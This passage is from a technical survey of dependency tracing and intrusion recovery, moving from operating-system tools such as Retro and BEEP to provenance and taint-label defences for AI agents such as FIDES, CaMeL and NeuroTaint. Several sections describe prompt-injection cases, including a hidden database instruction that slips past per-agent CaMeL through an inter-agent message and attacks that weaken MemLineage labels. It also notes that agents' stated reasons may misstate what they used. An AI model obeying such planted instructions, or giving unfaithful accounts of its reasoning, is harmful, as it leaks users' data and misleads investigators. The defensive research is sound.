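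| Eve's attack (designed) | 58 processes, 75 files | 513 processes, 300 files |
| Replaced login program (designed) | 530 processes, 303 files | 530 processes, 303 files |

In the last case, everyone who logged in had run the attacker's program, so the comparison did not let Retro skip anything. Retro also could not rerun the users' remote computers, so the administrator had to redo every session by hand. Kim concedes that this would be impractical on a real system, where the administrator might instead use Retro's list of affected sessions to decide which files to inspect.

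Retro's logging added 35–127% to running time and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day. The low figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, under the traffic of the last half-hour before a deadline. Compiling the Linux kernel took 89% longer. The largest slowdown was on a web server sending out small files as fast as it could, which fell from 7,260 requests a second to 3,195. The kernel and web server workloads generated 100–150 GB of logs a day. With a spare processor core to do the logging, the paper-submission site lost almost no speed and the other two workloads slowed by 18–33%.

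Storage also limits how far back a repair can reach, because Retro deletes its oldest logs when it runs out of space. Kim estimates that a 2 TB disk would hold logs for about two weeks under the heavy workloads and about a year for the paper-submission site. An administrator who discovers a break-in after its logs are deleted can't reverse it directly, though Retro may still be able to undo the intruder's later actions. Repair time depends more on the number of objects affected than on the length of the log. Retro repaired a small attack in 0.3 seconds when the log contained little else, and in 4.7 seconds when a kernel build had made the log 10,000 times larger.

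All of these results assume that the intruder has not tampered with the kernel or with Retro's logs and snapshots.

### Following an attack to other machines

Retro repairs one computer, but intruders often use one machine to break into the next. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, extends the method to groups of machines. Dare attaches a random token to each network connection, and the machines at both ends record it, so the connection links their two graphs. When repair on the first machine removes the intruder's outgoing connection, that machine sends the second a request to roll back its end, and the second undoes whatever followed from it.

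Dare also applies the comparison of inputs to network traffic. If a program sends the same bytes during repair as it did originally, Dare gives it the recorded replies without involving the other machine. Dare compares bytes rather than system calls because the calls can differ between runs for harmless reasons. For instance, a faster network may deliver data in one piece that previously arrived in several.

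Dare could rerun a process only from its start, which caused a further difficulty with programs that run continuously, such as the one that accepts remote logins. The researchers let developers mark the points where such a program is between requests. In a test on two machines with one intruder and ten legitimate logins, these marks reduced repair time from 3.7 seconds to 0.44 seconds. Dare can skip the program's work after the attack only if the developer has declared the marks trustworthy. This is reasonable if the program passes each connection to a separate process. If it doesn't, the intruder may have taken over the program itself.

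Dare requires every machine to run its software under the same administration. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, extended the approach with Aire, which recovers from attacks that spread between web services. Stolen passwords remain a problem for Dare. An intruder can read a password on one machine, store it outside the system and log in with it a week later. Dare has no record linking the theft to that login, so the administrator has to identify every improper use of the password.

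### Dependency explosion

Dare's marks are also relevant to a more general problem, which is that a log of system calls shows what a process read and wrote but not which inputs it used for which output. *ProTracer* (2016) describes the usual cautious assumption, that an input may have affected every output that came after it. For a long-running process, this assumption creates many false links, a problem known as *dependency explosion*. Suppose a server handles 100 unrelated requests in turn, each with one input and one output. The first output is linked to one input, the second to two, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 links, of which only 100 are real.

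Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, give an example in which a user viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites in 29 minutes. A link in one of the emails led to a malicious download. Tracing back from the malicious program through an ordinary system log produced a graph with 251 network connections. Choosing the connection closest in time to the download would have wrongly identified Google as the source, because the browser saved files with a delay.

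Their remedy is to divide each process into smaller *units*. Most long-running programs spend their time in a loop that waits for an event, handles it and waits again. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors, and found this structure in all of them. Their tool, BEEP, treats each pass through the loop as a unit, so an output depends only on the inputs in its own unit and in any units that passed work to it. In the email case, BEEP reduced the graph to six connections and identified the right email and website.

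Units sometimes pass work to one another. In the Apache web server, one part accepts a request and puts it in a queue, and another takes it out and answers it. BEEP has to record that exchange, or it would lose the connection between a request and its effects. It must also ignore memory that every unit uses, such as a shared buffer for log messages, because tracking it would link all the units together again. BEEP finds the loops and the relevant exchanges by analyzing a few training runs of the program, and doesn't need the source code.

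The effect was largest when Lee and colleagues traced forward. They had a colleague break into a machine that someone else was using, install a back door and edit the history file of the command shell, where a user types commands. The shell reads this file whenever it starts, so the ordinary log made everything the user did afterwards look like a result of the attack. Tracing with that log marked 348 processes and 512 files as affected, while tracing with BEEP marked four processes and one file. In a separate comparison that traced backward from 100 randomly chosen files, BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. BEEP increased running times by less than 1.4%, not counting the slowdown from the ordinary system log, and made the logs about 12% larger.

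A smaller graph may omit a real connection. The command shell lets a user rerun an old command from the history file. During training, BEEP found no exchanges through memory to record in the shell. If the user had rerun a command that the attacker planted in the history file, the graph would probably have missed the connection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that BEEP can miss a pattern of work that did not occur in training, though they consider this unlikely for a program's main tasks.

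*MPI* avoids training by having developers annotate the source code to show where each high-level task, such as work on one browser tab, begins and ends. It reports cleaner graphs than BEEP and ProTracer, with lower time and storage overhead, but someone has to understand each program well enough to annotate it. The same dependency explosion occurs inside a language model's context window, and LinEra's shorter windows reduced it in a similar way.

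## Recording an agent's dependencies while it runs

An agent's runtime, the software around the model, fills every context window and executes every tool call. It can therefore record most of what the agent reads and writes, including the exact text of each model call, but it can't observe which parts of that text the model relied on.

### Links the runtime can write without guessing

In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues build the provenance graph from two kinds of node, following W3C's split between entities and activities. An *artifact* has content, such as a claim or a tool result, and an *occurrence* is an event, such as a model call or a memory write. Ordinary logs often keep a tool call and its result in one record, but the graph separates them, so an investigator can treat a false result as the root of an error without treating the call as faulty.

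Nine kinds of link connect the nodes:

| Link | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step took in an artifact | Runtime record |
| Generate | A step produced an artifact | Runtime record |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one | Runtime record, if the store keeps versions |
| Derive | One artifact's content is a transformation of another's | Relation between the two contents |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen | Test of what happens without it, or runtime record if an event started the step |
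| Depend-on | Something shaped a step's arguments or behaviour | Test of what happens without it |
| Support | An artifact gives a reason to accept a claim or action | Reading both |
| Contradict | Two artifacts conflict | Reading both |
| Invalidate | One artifact makes another unusable as evidence | Reading both, and knowing their dates and authority |

Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin. The runtime records *instrumented* links as events happen. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards. The agent supplies *declared* links, for instance by citing a source. Use and generate links are always instrumented, while depend-on links, which come closest to recording influence, are always inferred.

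Use, generate and update links are enough to find a first affected set. The search starts with the root, adds every step that used it and everything those steps generated, and repeats until it finds nothing new. In the purchasing case, it finds m1, c1, o1, m2 and o2, although D did not influence o2.

Asking the agent why it acted is an unreliable way to narrow the set. Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest kind because a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. Its stated reasoning is text it produced, not an observation of the computation behind the decision. Suppose the agent explained order o2 with "we prefer A". An investigator who believed this would count the order as influenced by D, although B never stocked the part. If the agent had instead justified o1 by A's delivery times, the investigator might wrongly clear that order. Stated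 reasons can help an investigator decide what to check first, but an agent's failure to mention an input is a poor reason to delete the link to it.

### What PROV-AGENT captures

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance vocabulary to agents and provides a recorder for it. A developer adds one line of code above each tool function, and the recorder saves the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool called the model, the recorder links the tool's run to that call. The provenance graph also includes steps that involve no AI, such as simulations, and can record where each step ran.

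Souza and colleagues designed the recorder with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in mind. Sensors collect data on each printed layer, a physics model predicts the results of possible settings for the next layer, and an agent running on GPT-4o chooses among those settings. If a choice looks wrong, an engineer can trace it back through the prompt and response to the sensor data, then search forward for later results that used it. The agent considers its previous decision each time, so a forward search from a bad decision at layer 2 returns every later decision in the print, which can have thousands of layers. The researchers demonstrated such queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but did not measure how many of the returned decisions the error had changed.

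### A bad read at step 3

Suppose an agent works through a 20-step session in one context window. Each step is a model call followed by a tool call, and the runtime appends the result to the window. The agent opens document D at step 3, so D is in the window from step 4 to step 20. Any text in the window may affect anything the model writes after it. To avoid missing an affected step, a tracing rule therefore has to mark all 17 of these steps and every memory, message or order they produced.

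Suppose D influenced only four of those steps. At step 5 the agent concluded that B was ineligible, at step 9 it drew up a shortlist without B, at step 12 it checked stock only at A, and at step 16 it placed an order. The rule flags all four, along with 13 steps that D did not change.

Removing D from the window partway through wouldn't shrink the marked set. If the runtime drops D after step 8, the window still contains text the model wrote with D in view. A summary made at step 8 would also be written with D in view. A sub-agent starts with a fresh window, but its instructions may come from an exposed step. BEEP could split a web server's work into separate requests, but an agent's steps share a window so that each can build on earlier ones.

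### Taint labels

A *taint label* is a mark attached to data from an untrusted source and copied to whatever is produced from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that labels an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The simplest labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and a combination of data takes the worse label:

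T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U.

FIDES gives a model's reply the combined label of everything in the model's context window, because nobody can track labels precisely through a language model. It refuses a consequential tool call, such as a payment, if the label is U. In the 20-step session, an agent with ordinary context handling could not make such calls from step 4 onwards. Security researchers call this spread of labels *label creep*.

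An investigator also can't tell from a plain U label whether a value came from D or from some other untrusted page. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written the data. When data are combined, the new label is the union of the lists. Labels could list document identifiers in the same way. An output produced from D and a price list P would have the label {D, P}, and a search for D would find it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a web agent could label text by the website it came from.

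Splitting the work among several agents slows the spread of labels. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls in which an agent exposed to labelled data kept the label permanently. The simulation used no language model and modelled labels for sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule. The share of labelled tool calls fell as the number of agents rose. It was also lower when agents could communicate directly, because messages then didn't expose the agents in between. Assigning the tools that introduce labels to a few agents lowered the share further. Even with the best layout, much of the spread remained, and adding directly connected agents greatly increased the number of connections to monitor.

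### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

FIDES limits label creep by keeping untrusted text out of the window of the *planner*, the model that chooses what to do next. It uses three mechanisms:

- **Passing by reference.** If a tool result has a worse label than the planner's window, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask a tool to send the contents to someone without reading them.
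- **An isolated model call.** If someone has to summarise or interpret the contents, a second model with no tools does so. Its answer goes into another labelled variable.
- **Constrained values.** The planner sometimes has to learn something from the data to choose its next step. It can ask the isolated model for an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, and read that.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar entry. The isolated model tells the planner yes or no. If yes, it also extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. An instruction in an email, such as "send the user's files to this address", can't reach the planner, because the planner reads only the yes or no.

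CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads any data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An isolated model extracts information from documents when the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules for each tool call. Part of a plan for the purchasing agent might look like this:

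```
doc = read_document("D")
expired = ask_isolated_model("Has B's certificate expired?", doc)
if not expired:
    quote = request_quote("B")
```

This restores some of what a database query provides. The program shows that `expired` came from `doc` and that the quote depended on `expired`. Steps elsewhere in the program that use neither value need no link to D. The request for the quote appears in a branch that did not run, so the program also provides evidence of the quote that the agent never requested.

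Both designs aim mainly to stop hidden instructions, but document D contains a false fact instead, and a one-word answer is enough to pass that on. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let a consequential action depend on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data, because the data then has only one bit of influence, but that bit is enough to exclude B. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that untrusted data can still decide which branch of a CaMeL plan runs. A runtime used for tracing should therefore keep the link from D to the answer even when its security policy allows the action.

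### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, using GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, with a simple average of the four settings in the last row:

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
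| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

With checks on, none of the benchmark's attacks achieved a result the policies were meant to prevent, while 152 succeeded against the basic agent without checks. FIDES recovered only a small part of the lost work. Some failures were intended, such as refusing to make a payment after reading instructions in an untrusted file. In others, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or called tools it didn't need. The travel tasks mostly used tools the policy allowed after untrusted reads, so the checks did not hurt the basic agent there, but handling variables did hurt FIDES.

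An operator who only wants a record can keep the labels and turn off blocking. With GPT-4o, FIDES without checks averaged 60.6%, so the isolation alone lowered the average by 23.7 points. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, the drop was 6.3 points.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL more recently, also without security policies. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, in which a lead agent delegates to four specialists, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. The planner must write the code that handles a tool's result before seeing that result, so the researchers first had to add descriptions of what each tool returns.

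Overhead may be higher for longer jobs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for AgentDojo tasks averaged only 4.9 tool calls, and describes computer-use tasks as substantially harder. Planning in advance is difficult when the agent doesn't know what it will find on the screen.

### Dropping links that the model did not use

Another approach leaves the agent's design unchanged and tries to identify which inputs each model call used. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, examined model calls in open-source programs whose prompt templates have slots for values such as a question or a document. The output showed no observable use of only 12–14% of the slot contents. For a single call, marking the output as dependent on every input is therefore right for almost nine in ten slots. This rule does worse in a long session because its errors carry over from one call to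 the next. An agent's context window may also contain many more unrelated items than a template has slots.

Sightline uses *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model moves information from one position in a text to another. Xu and colleagues proved that, for small changes, an input can affect the output of a standard transformer only through attention to it. In practice, a model gives at least a little attention to everything in its context window. Xu and colleagues also proved that an input can determine the output even when it receives very little attention, so no attention threshold can rule out influence. Sightline instead learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use, and the user chooses an acceptable rate of missed links.

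Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of false links, depending on the model, when set to miss about 1% of true ones. It also removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent. The test takes 0.12–0.20 seconds per call, and if a model's attention isn't accessible, the test can use an open-weаights model's attention instead. The 1% miss rate is an average over calls like those in the calibration set. If misses were independent, a chain of 17 links would lose at least one about 16% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁷). For tracing, it would be safer to keep the links that Sightline rejects and mark them as doubtful.

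### Labels at memory writes and summaries

Labels are lost when a session ends unless the runtime saves them with each memory, as *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) reports that FIDES keeps labels only while a session runs. Without saved labels, the purchasing agent loads "prefer A" weeks later and treats it as its own sound conclusion.

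Agents often lose track of dependencies when they summarize. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls provenance "usually the first casualty of consolidation", because one unsourced summary replaces many episodes that had sources. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes the same loss when models paraphrase or combine text, but warns that distrusting everything derived from untrusted data could block much useful work.

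*PerMIT* (2026) takes the strict approach, in which the runtime never edits a memory or changes its label. When an isolated model summarises untrusted text, the summary becomes a new untrusted memory. To make the summary trusted, the runtime shows it to the user and, if the user accepts it, saves a trusted copy and keeps the untrusted original. This preserves the history, but a user who believes the false statement about B's certificate would make it trusted by accepting it.

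*AgentKernel* (2026) compares two ways of labelling what an agent saves from a session. Giving every memory the session's worst label catches every memory that untrusted input influenced, but one untrusted page makes all of the session's memories untrusted. AgentKernel instead labels each memory by the passages that support it. This keeps more memories usable, but an attacker can blur the boundaries between sources so that a memory gets too mild a label. AgentKernel leaves this risk in place and separately limits what the agent can execute.

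In MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou store each memory with a list of its parents, which are all the entries that were in the context window when the agent wrote it. Each parent has a weight from 0 to 1, which can be set to 1 for every parent or come from a second model's judgement or from attention. A new memory takes the worst label among parents whose weight exceeds a threshold, so the label can be lost over a series of weak links. In one scripted test, the first link had a weight of 0.9 and each later link had 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link's weight was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, which would fall below a threshold of 0.3.

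If no parent exceeds the threshold, MemLineage labels the memory trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by getting the second model to give every parent a low score. MemLineage keeps the parent list even when the untrusted label is lost, so an investigator could repeat the search with the threshold at zero.

### Labels in messages between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how a message can remove a label even when every agent is protected. They built a system with a lead agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

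CaMeL handled the instruction as untrusted data in the database agent and the lead agent, and neither agent changed its plan. The lead agent then put the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the request as coming from its user, so its planner read the hidden instruction as trusted text and added the email to the plan.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. One contains plain instructions, and the interpreter rejects it if any of the text came from a tool. The other contains named values, which keep their provenance when they are passed to the receiving agent. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on AssetOpsBench tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower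 than that of separate CaMeL agents, or 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

If the purchasing agent sent a separate ordering agent a request containing the words "order from A", the link to D would be lost. Sending the supplier's name as a labelled value would preserve the link. The interpreter can only track values that pass through it, so it would still miss a supplier name written directly into the plan after someone had read D.

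### Whether a later step counts as dependent

Designers disagree about whether time order alone should create a link. Gregory and colleagues assume that it should once an agent is exposed, and because their simulated agents have memory, they apply the label to everything an exposed agent does afterwards. Wang and colleagues' survey deliberately leaves time order out of its nine links. Each node has a timestamp, but a step is recorded as depending on an earlier one only if an explicit link connects them.

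The repair system in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) follows only explicit links when it looks for contaminated steps, because a step that came later may still be valid. When it selects which contaminated steps to rerun, it also follows time order, on the assumption that an earlier step could have affected the final answer.

The 20-step session illustrates each rule's drawbacks. Suppose the runtime recorded explicit links from D to the claim at step 5, from that claim to the shortlist at step 9, and from the shortlist to the order at step 16. At step 12, the agent checked stock only at A because D was in its context, but it named no source.

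| Rule | Steps marked | Unaffected steps marked | Affected steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step after the read | 4–20 | 13 | None |
| Explicit links only | 5, 9, 16 | None | Step 12 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their system will fail to detect contamination if links are missing. If the runtime records the full contents of every window, much of the disagreement disappears. Steps 4 to 20 all have use links to D, so time order adds nothing within the session. A later session with a fresh window can depend on D only through what it loads, such as memories, files or messages, so it would be a mistake to mark it just because it came later.

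If the runtime saved only the sources that the agent named, time order is safer than the explicit links for tracing influence within a session, because those links depend on the agent's own account of what it used.

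## Inferring dependencies from ordinary logs afterwards

An operator who never installed a provenance recorder may still have logs of prompts, tool calls and outputs. When the manufacturer learns that document D was false, it can search these logs for the step that read D and for later text that resembles it. The logs don't record which steps depended on D, so investigators have to infer this. They can compare texts, follow the order of events, or use a language model to identify likely dependencies from the log.

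### How NeuroTaint matches sources to actions

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which audits an agent's log after the run. It looks for paths from untrusted *sources*, such as web searches and emails, to consequential *sinks*, such as sending an email or running code. The user lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks. For each sink call, NeuroTaint works through these steps:

1. It collects candidate sources from a graph of tool calls that extends across sessions. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label with the text, and it restores the label when a later session retrieves that text. A restored label is not yet a finding. It only makes the source a candidate.
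2. It looks for an exact marker. NeuroTaint adds a unique string to whatever a source returns, and the same string in the sink's arguments is strong evidence that text travelled from one to the other.
3. It computes the *longest common subsequence*, the longest series of words or characters that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.
4. It compares meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector), and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. NeuroTaint reports a match if the similarity is at least 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
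5. It splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with the sink. One relevant paragraph has little effect on the vector of a long web page, so step 4 can miss it.
6. If no text matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call had the source returned something neutral, such as "No relevant information found."

In step 3, NeuroTaint divides the length of the common subsequence by the length of the shorter text and reports a match if the score is at least 0.15. Suppose D states "B's safety certificate has expired" and the agent sends the message "certificate expired, avoid B". The common subsequence, counted in words, is "certificate expired", so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. The threshold is low because sink arguments tend to be short, but it also accepts weak matches. One shared word in a six-word argument scores 1/6 ≈ 0.17.

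Steps 1 and 2 need preparation because NeuroTaint has to add its markers and save its labels while the agent is running. An investigator who starts from an ordinary log has only the text comparisons and the question to the model. To connect two sessions, the investigator must match each retrieved memory to the write that created it, using an identifier or the text. This is harder if the agent rewrote the memory in between.

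The text comparisons could link D to memory m1, which repeats the statement about the certificate. They would probably not link D to order o1, which contains a part number, a quantity and A's name. Finding that link would then depend on step 6, where a model predicts what the agent would have done without D, and nobody reruns the agent. For o1, the prediction depends on B's price, which is missing from the log. The model also outputs its own confidence score from 0 to 1, which Cai and colleagues warn against reading as a calibrated probability.

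NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time, so it has the same weakness as testing false database rows one by one. If D and a second false page both reported that B's certificate had expired, NeuroTaint could miss the influence of both, because neutralising either page would leave the other in place.

NeuroTaint also starts its check only when the agent calls a sink. It therefore misses the quote that the agent never requested from B, as well as memory writes unless the user declares them as sinks.

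### The TaintBench results

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled these flows, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half, the source's content should reach the sink or change what the agent does, while in the rest, any source and sink present are not connected in either way. The agents ran on gpt-4.1-mini, an older model. Cai and colleagues ran each scenario five times and scored NeuroTaint on its majority verdict.

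Of the scenarios that NeuroTaint flagged, 92.1% really had a flow according to the labels (its precision), and it flagged 93.5% of all the scenarios that had one (its recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928. FIDES scored 0.522. The table shows how many of the 200 scenarios with a flow each system flagged:

| Type of flow | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
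| Text drawn from several fragments of a source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Text paraphrased over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Text carried across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source changed the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it appears from the scores. FIDES keeps no labels between sessions, so its low score on flows across sessions was predictable. Another 40 of its 92 misses come from four frameworks in which it flagged nothing, which may reflect a poor fit with those frameworks more than a limit of the method.

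Cai and colleagues labelled a scenario positive if its specification called for the source to reach or change the sink, and two of them reviewed every template and a selection of runs. They did not remove the source and rerun the agent to see whether the agent's action changed. NeuroTaint's recall therefore measures the share of intended flows it found, which may differ from actual influence.

The difference grows with stronger models, which more often refuse to act on planted text. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. A scenario keeps its positive label even if the agent never makes the call, so recall is lowered both by flows that NeuroTaint missed and by flows that never happened.

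Fourteen of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms came from scenarios in which the sink merely dealt with the same topic as the source. TaintBench has only 14 such scenarios, so NeuroTaint got them all wrong. That would be a serious weakness on the manufacturer's logs, where almost everything concerns suppliers, parts and prices. If half of the 200 scenarios without a flow had been of this kind, and NeuroTaint had still flagged them all, its precision would have been about 65%. Cai and colleagues mention a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If those policies applied to the scenarios without a flow, the stricter threshold itself would have prevented some false alarms.

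NeuroTaint's matches are most useful to an investigator as a list of places to look. The audit takes only about 0.25 seconds per recorded run. Copied text is good evidence of a link, but a match on topic alone is weak evidence, and a step with no match may still have been influenced by the corrupted input.

### Working backward from a failure

Some investigations begin with a failure whose cause is unknown. Wang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, describes a tool that builds a graph from the log and searches it backward from the step where the error appeared. It uses three kinds of link:

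- A sequential link connects one action to the same agent's next action.
- A communication link connects the sending of a message to its receipt by another agent.
- A data link connects an action that produced a value to an action that used it, which AgentTrace detects by tracking references to variables.

The backward search collects every earlier step within a set number of links. AgentTrace then scores each candidate without calling a language model:

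score = 0.70 × position + 0.20 × structure + 0.05 × content + 0.03 × flow + 0.02 × confidence

Position covers how early the step came and how far it was from the error. Structure covers how many links lead to and from the step and how many later steps can be reached from it. The other terms cover features such as the word "error" in the text, a handover between agents, and hedging.

On 550 synthetic failures of 8–15 steps, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases. GPT-4, given the whole log in its prompt, did so in 68.5%. AgentTrace took 0.12 seconds per log, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4.

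Position features alone reached 87.3%, and structure features alone only 34.5%. Wang planted 60% of the bugs at steps 2 and 3 and none at step 1, so tuning a score on similar cases could make it favor those steps. Wang replies that early decisions do shape the rest of a run in many deployed systems. AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the bugs planted at step 7 or later, which a preference for early steps would not explain. Real logs can be much longer than 15 steps and contain failures with several causes, and Wang tested neither.

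An investigator could follow the same links forward from the step that read document D. But 61% of the links in these graphs are sequential, and together they connect each of an agent's actions to everything it did afterwards. A forward search would therefore return nearly the whole session, as a rule based on time order does. The ranking wouldn't narrow the results, because Wang designed it to find causes, not effects.

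### Benchmarks for finding the faulty step

Most research on reading agent logs is about *failure attribution*, identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark Who&When, which contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The task is to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best scores at the time were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

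More recently, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, raised the best scores on Who&When to 72.3% and 52.7%. Their method, DeFA, reconstructs a dependency graph before it looks for a culprit:

1. A language model works out the log's conventions, such as how a tool request pairs with its result, and ordinary code applies them to the whole log.
2. The model adds links where a later step uses earlier content, for instance a number from a retrieved table.
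3. It lists suspicious steps and traces where each one's information came from and what later steps did with it.
4. It picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have turned the failure into a success.

In one run from the benchmark, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film in tenth place, and at step 19 the system reported five shared films instead of six. DeFA linked the three steps, found that the table contained the missing film, and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

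The gain came more from the method than from newer models. When Deng and colleagues simply gave each of three 2026 models the whole log, the models found the exact step in only 14.7–17.9% of cases. But they came within three steps of it in 61–73% of cases, compared with 69–72% for DeFA. An investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from the graph.

In principle, one could follow DeFA's links forward from document D to find the steps it affected. But Deng and colleagues measured whether DeFA named the right culprit, not whether its graph included every dependency, so it is unclear how many of those steps the search would miss.

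People labelled the failures in Who&When by reading logs, but later benchmarks often create failures on purpose. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes more than 2,000 failed runs with known errors, made by adding faults to successful runs and correcting steps in failed ones. *Who&When Pro* has 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers replayed a successful run up to a chosen step and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept the run only if it then failed, so each label rests on an actual change in the outcome.

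DeFA found the exact step where the error was planted in 80.3% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, but planted errors can be easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested a classifier that read one step's reasoning at a time, with no information about how the steps were connected. It found the planted error in 95–100% of runs from ALFAgent and smolagents, the two agent systems in the benchmark that record reasoning. In ALFAgent, no reasoning appears after the planted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. DeFA's score includes runs from both systems, which together with a third, MathChat, supplied 211 of the 300 runs.

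A failure may also have more than one right explanation. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that several are often plausible, and that limitations in earlier benchmarks largely account for the models' poor scores. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts label 220 failed runs for a benchmark called TraceElephant. Before the experts discussed their answers, their agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

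Chen and colleagues also attribute a failure to a later agent if that agent was responsible for catching the mistake and missed it. This rule is more useful for fixing a system than for tracing a corrupted input. Suppose the manufacturer has a reviewing agent that checks certificates, and it approves the shortlist without B. The rule identifies the reviewer as the source of the failure, so the manufacturer would know what to repair but would not be led to document D.

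All of these benchmarks start from a failed run and score how well a method finds the cause. Order o1 went through normally and the part arrived, so there may be no failure to start from. A high score also doesn't show that a method can list everything a false document affected.

### What the log has to contain

Many logs record an agent's outputs but not its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. On TraceElephant, an automated investigator with full records named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the investigator had full records and could also rerun the system from a suspected step, it found the right step in 33.3% of cases. In all of these tests,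 it was given the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, it named the right agent in 59.1% of cases and the right step in 26.1%, using full records.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) examines which log fields an investigator needs. In each faulty run, one component chooses a valid reference that points to the wrong record. Several steps later, the software looks up the reference, a tool updates the wrong record without any error, and a final check detects the mismatch. This resembles the purchasing case, where every step after D may work as designed.

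Zhu and Pu tested how well five language models could find where each fault began. With the full log, the models' accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%. Zhu and Pu then cut the log down to the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The models could still detect almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the origin at most 0.5% of the time. A log can therefore be good enough for detecting failures but almost useless for tracing them. Operators can record more than this under OpenTelemetry, however, and Zhu and Pu describe their choice of fields as conservative.

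The most important field was the reference each component chose. Without it, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Zhu and Pu had built the faults in pairs that differed only in where the wrong choice occurred, so hiding the choices made the two logs in each pair identical.

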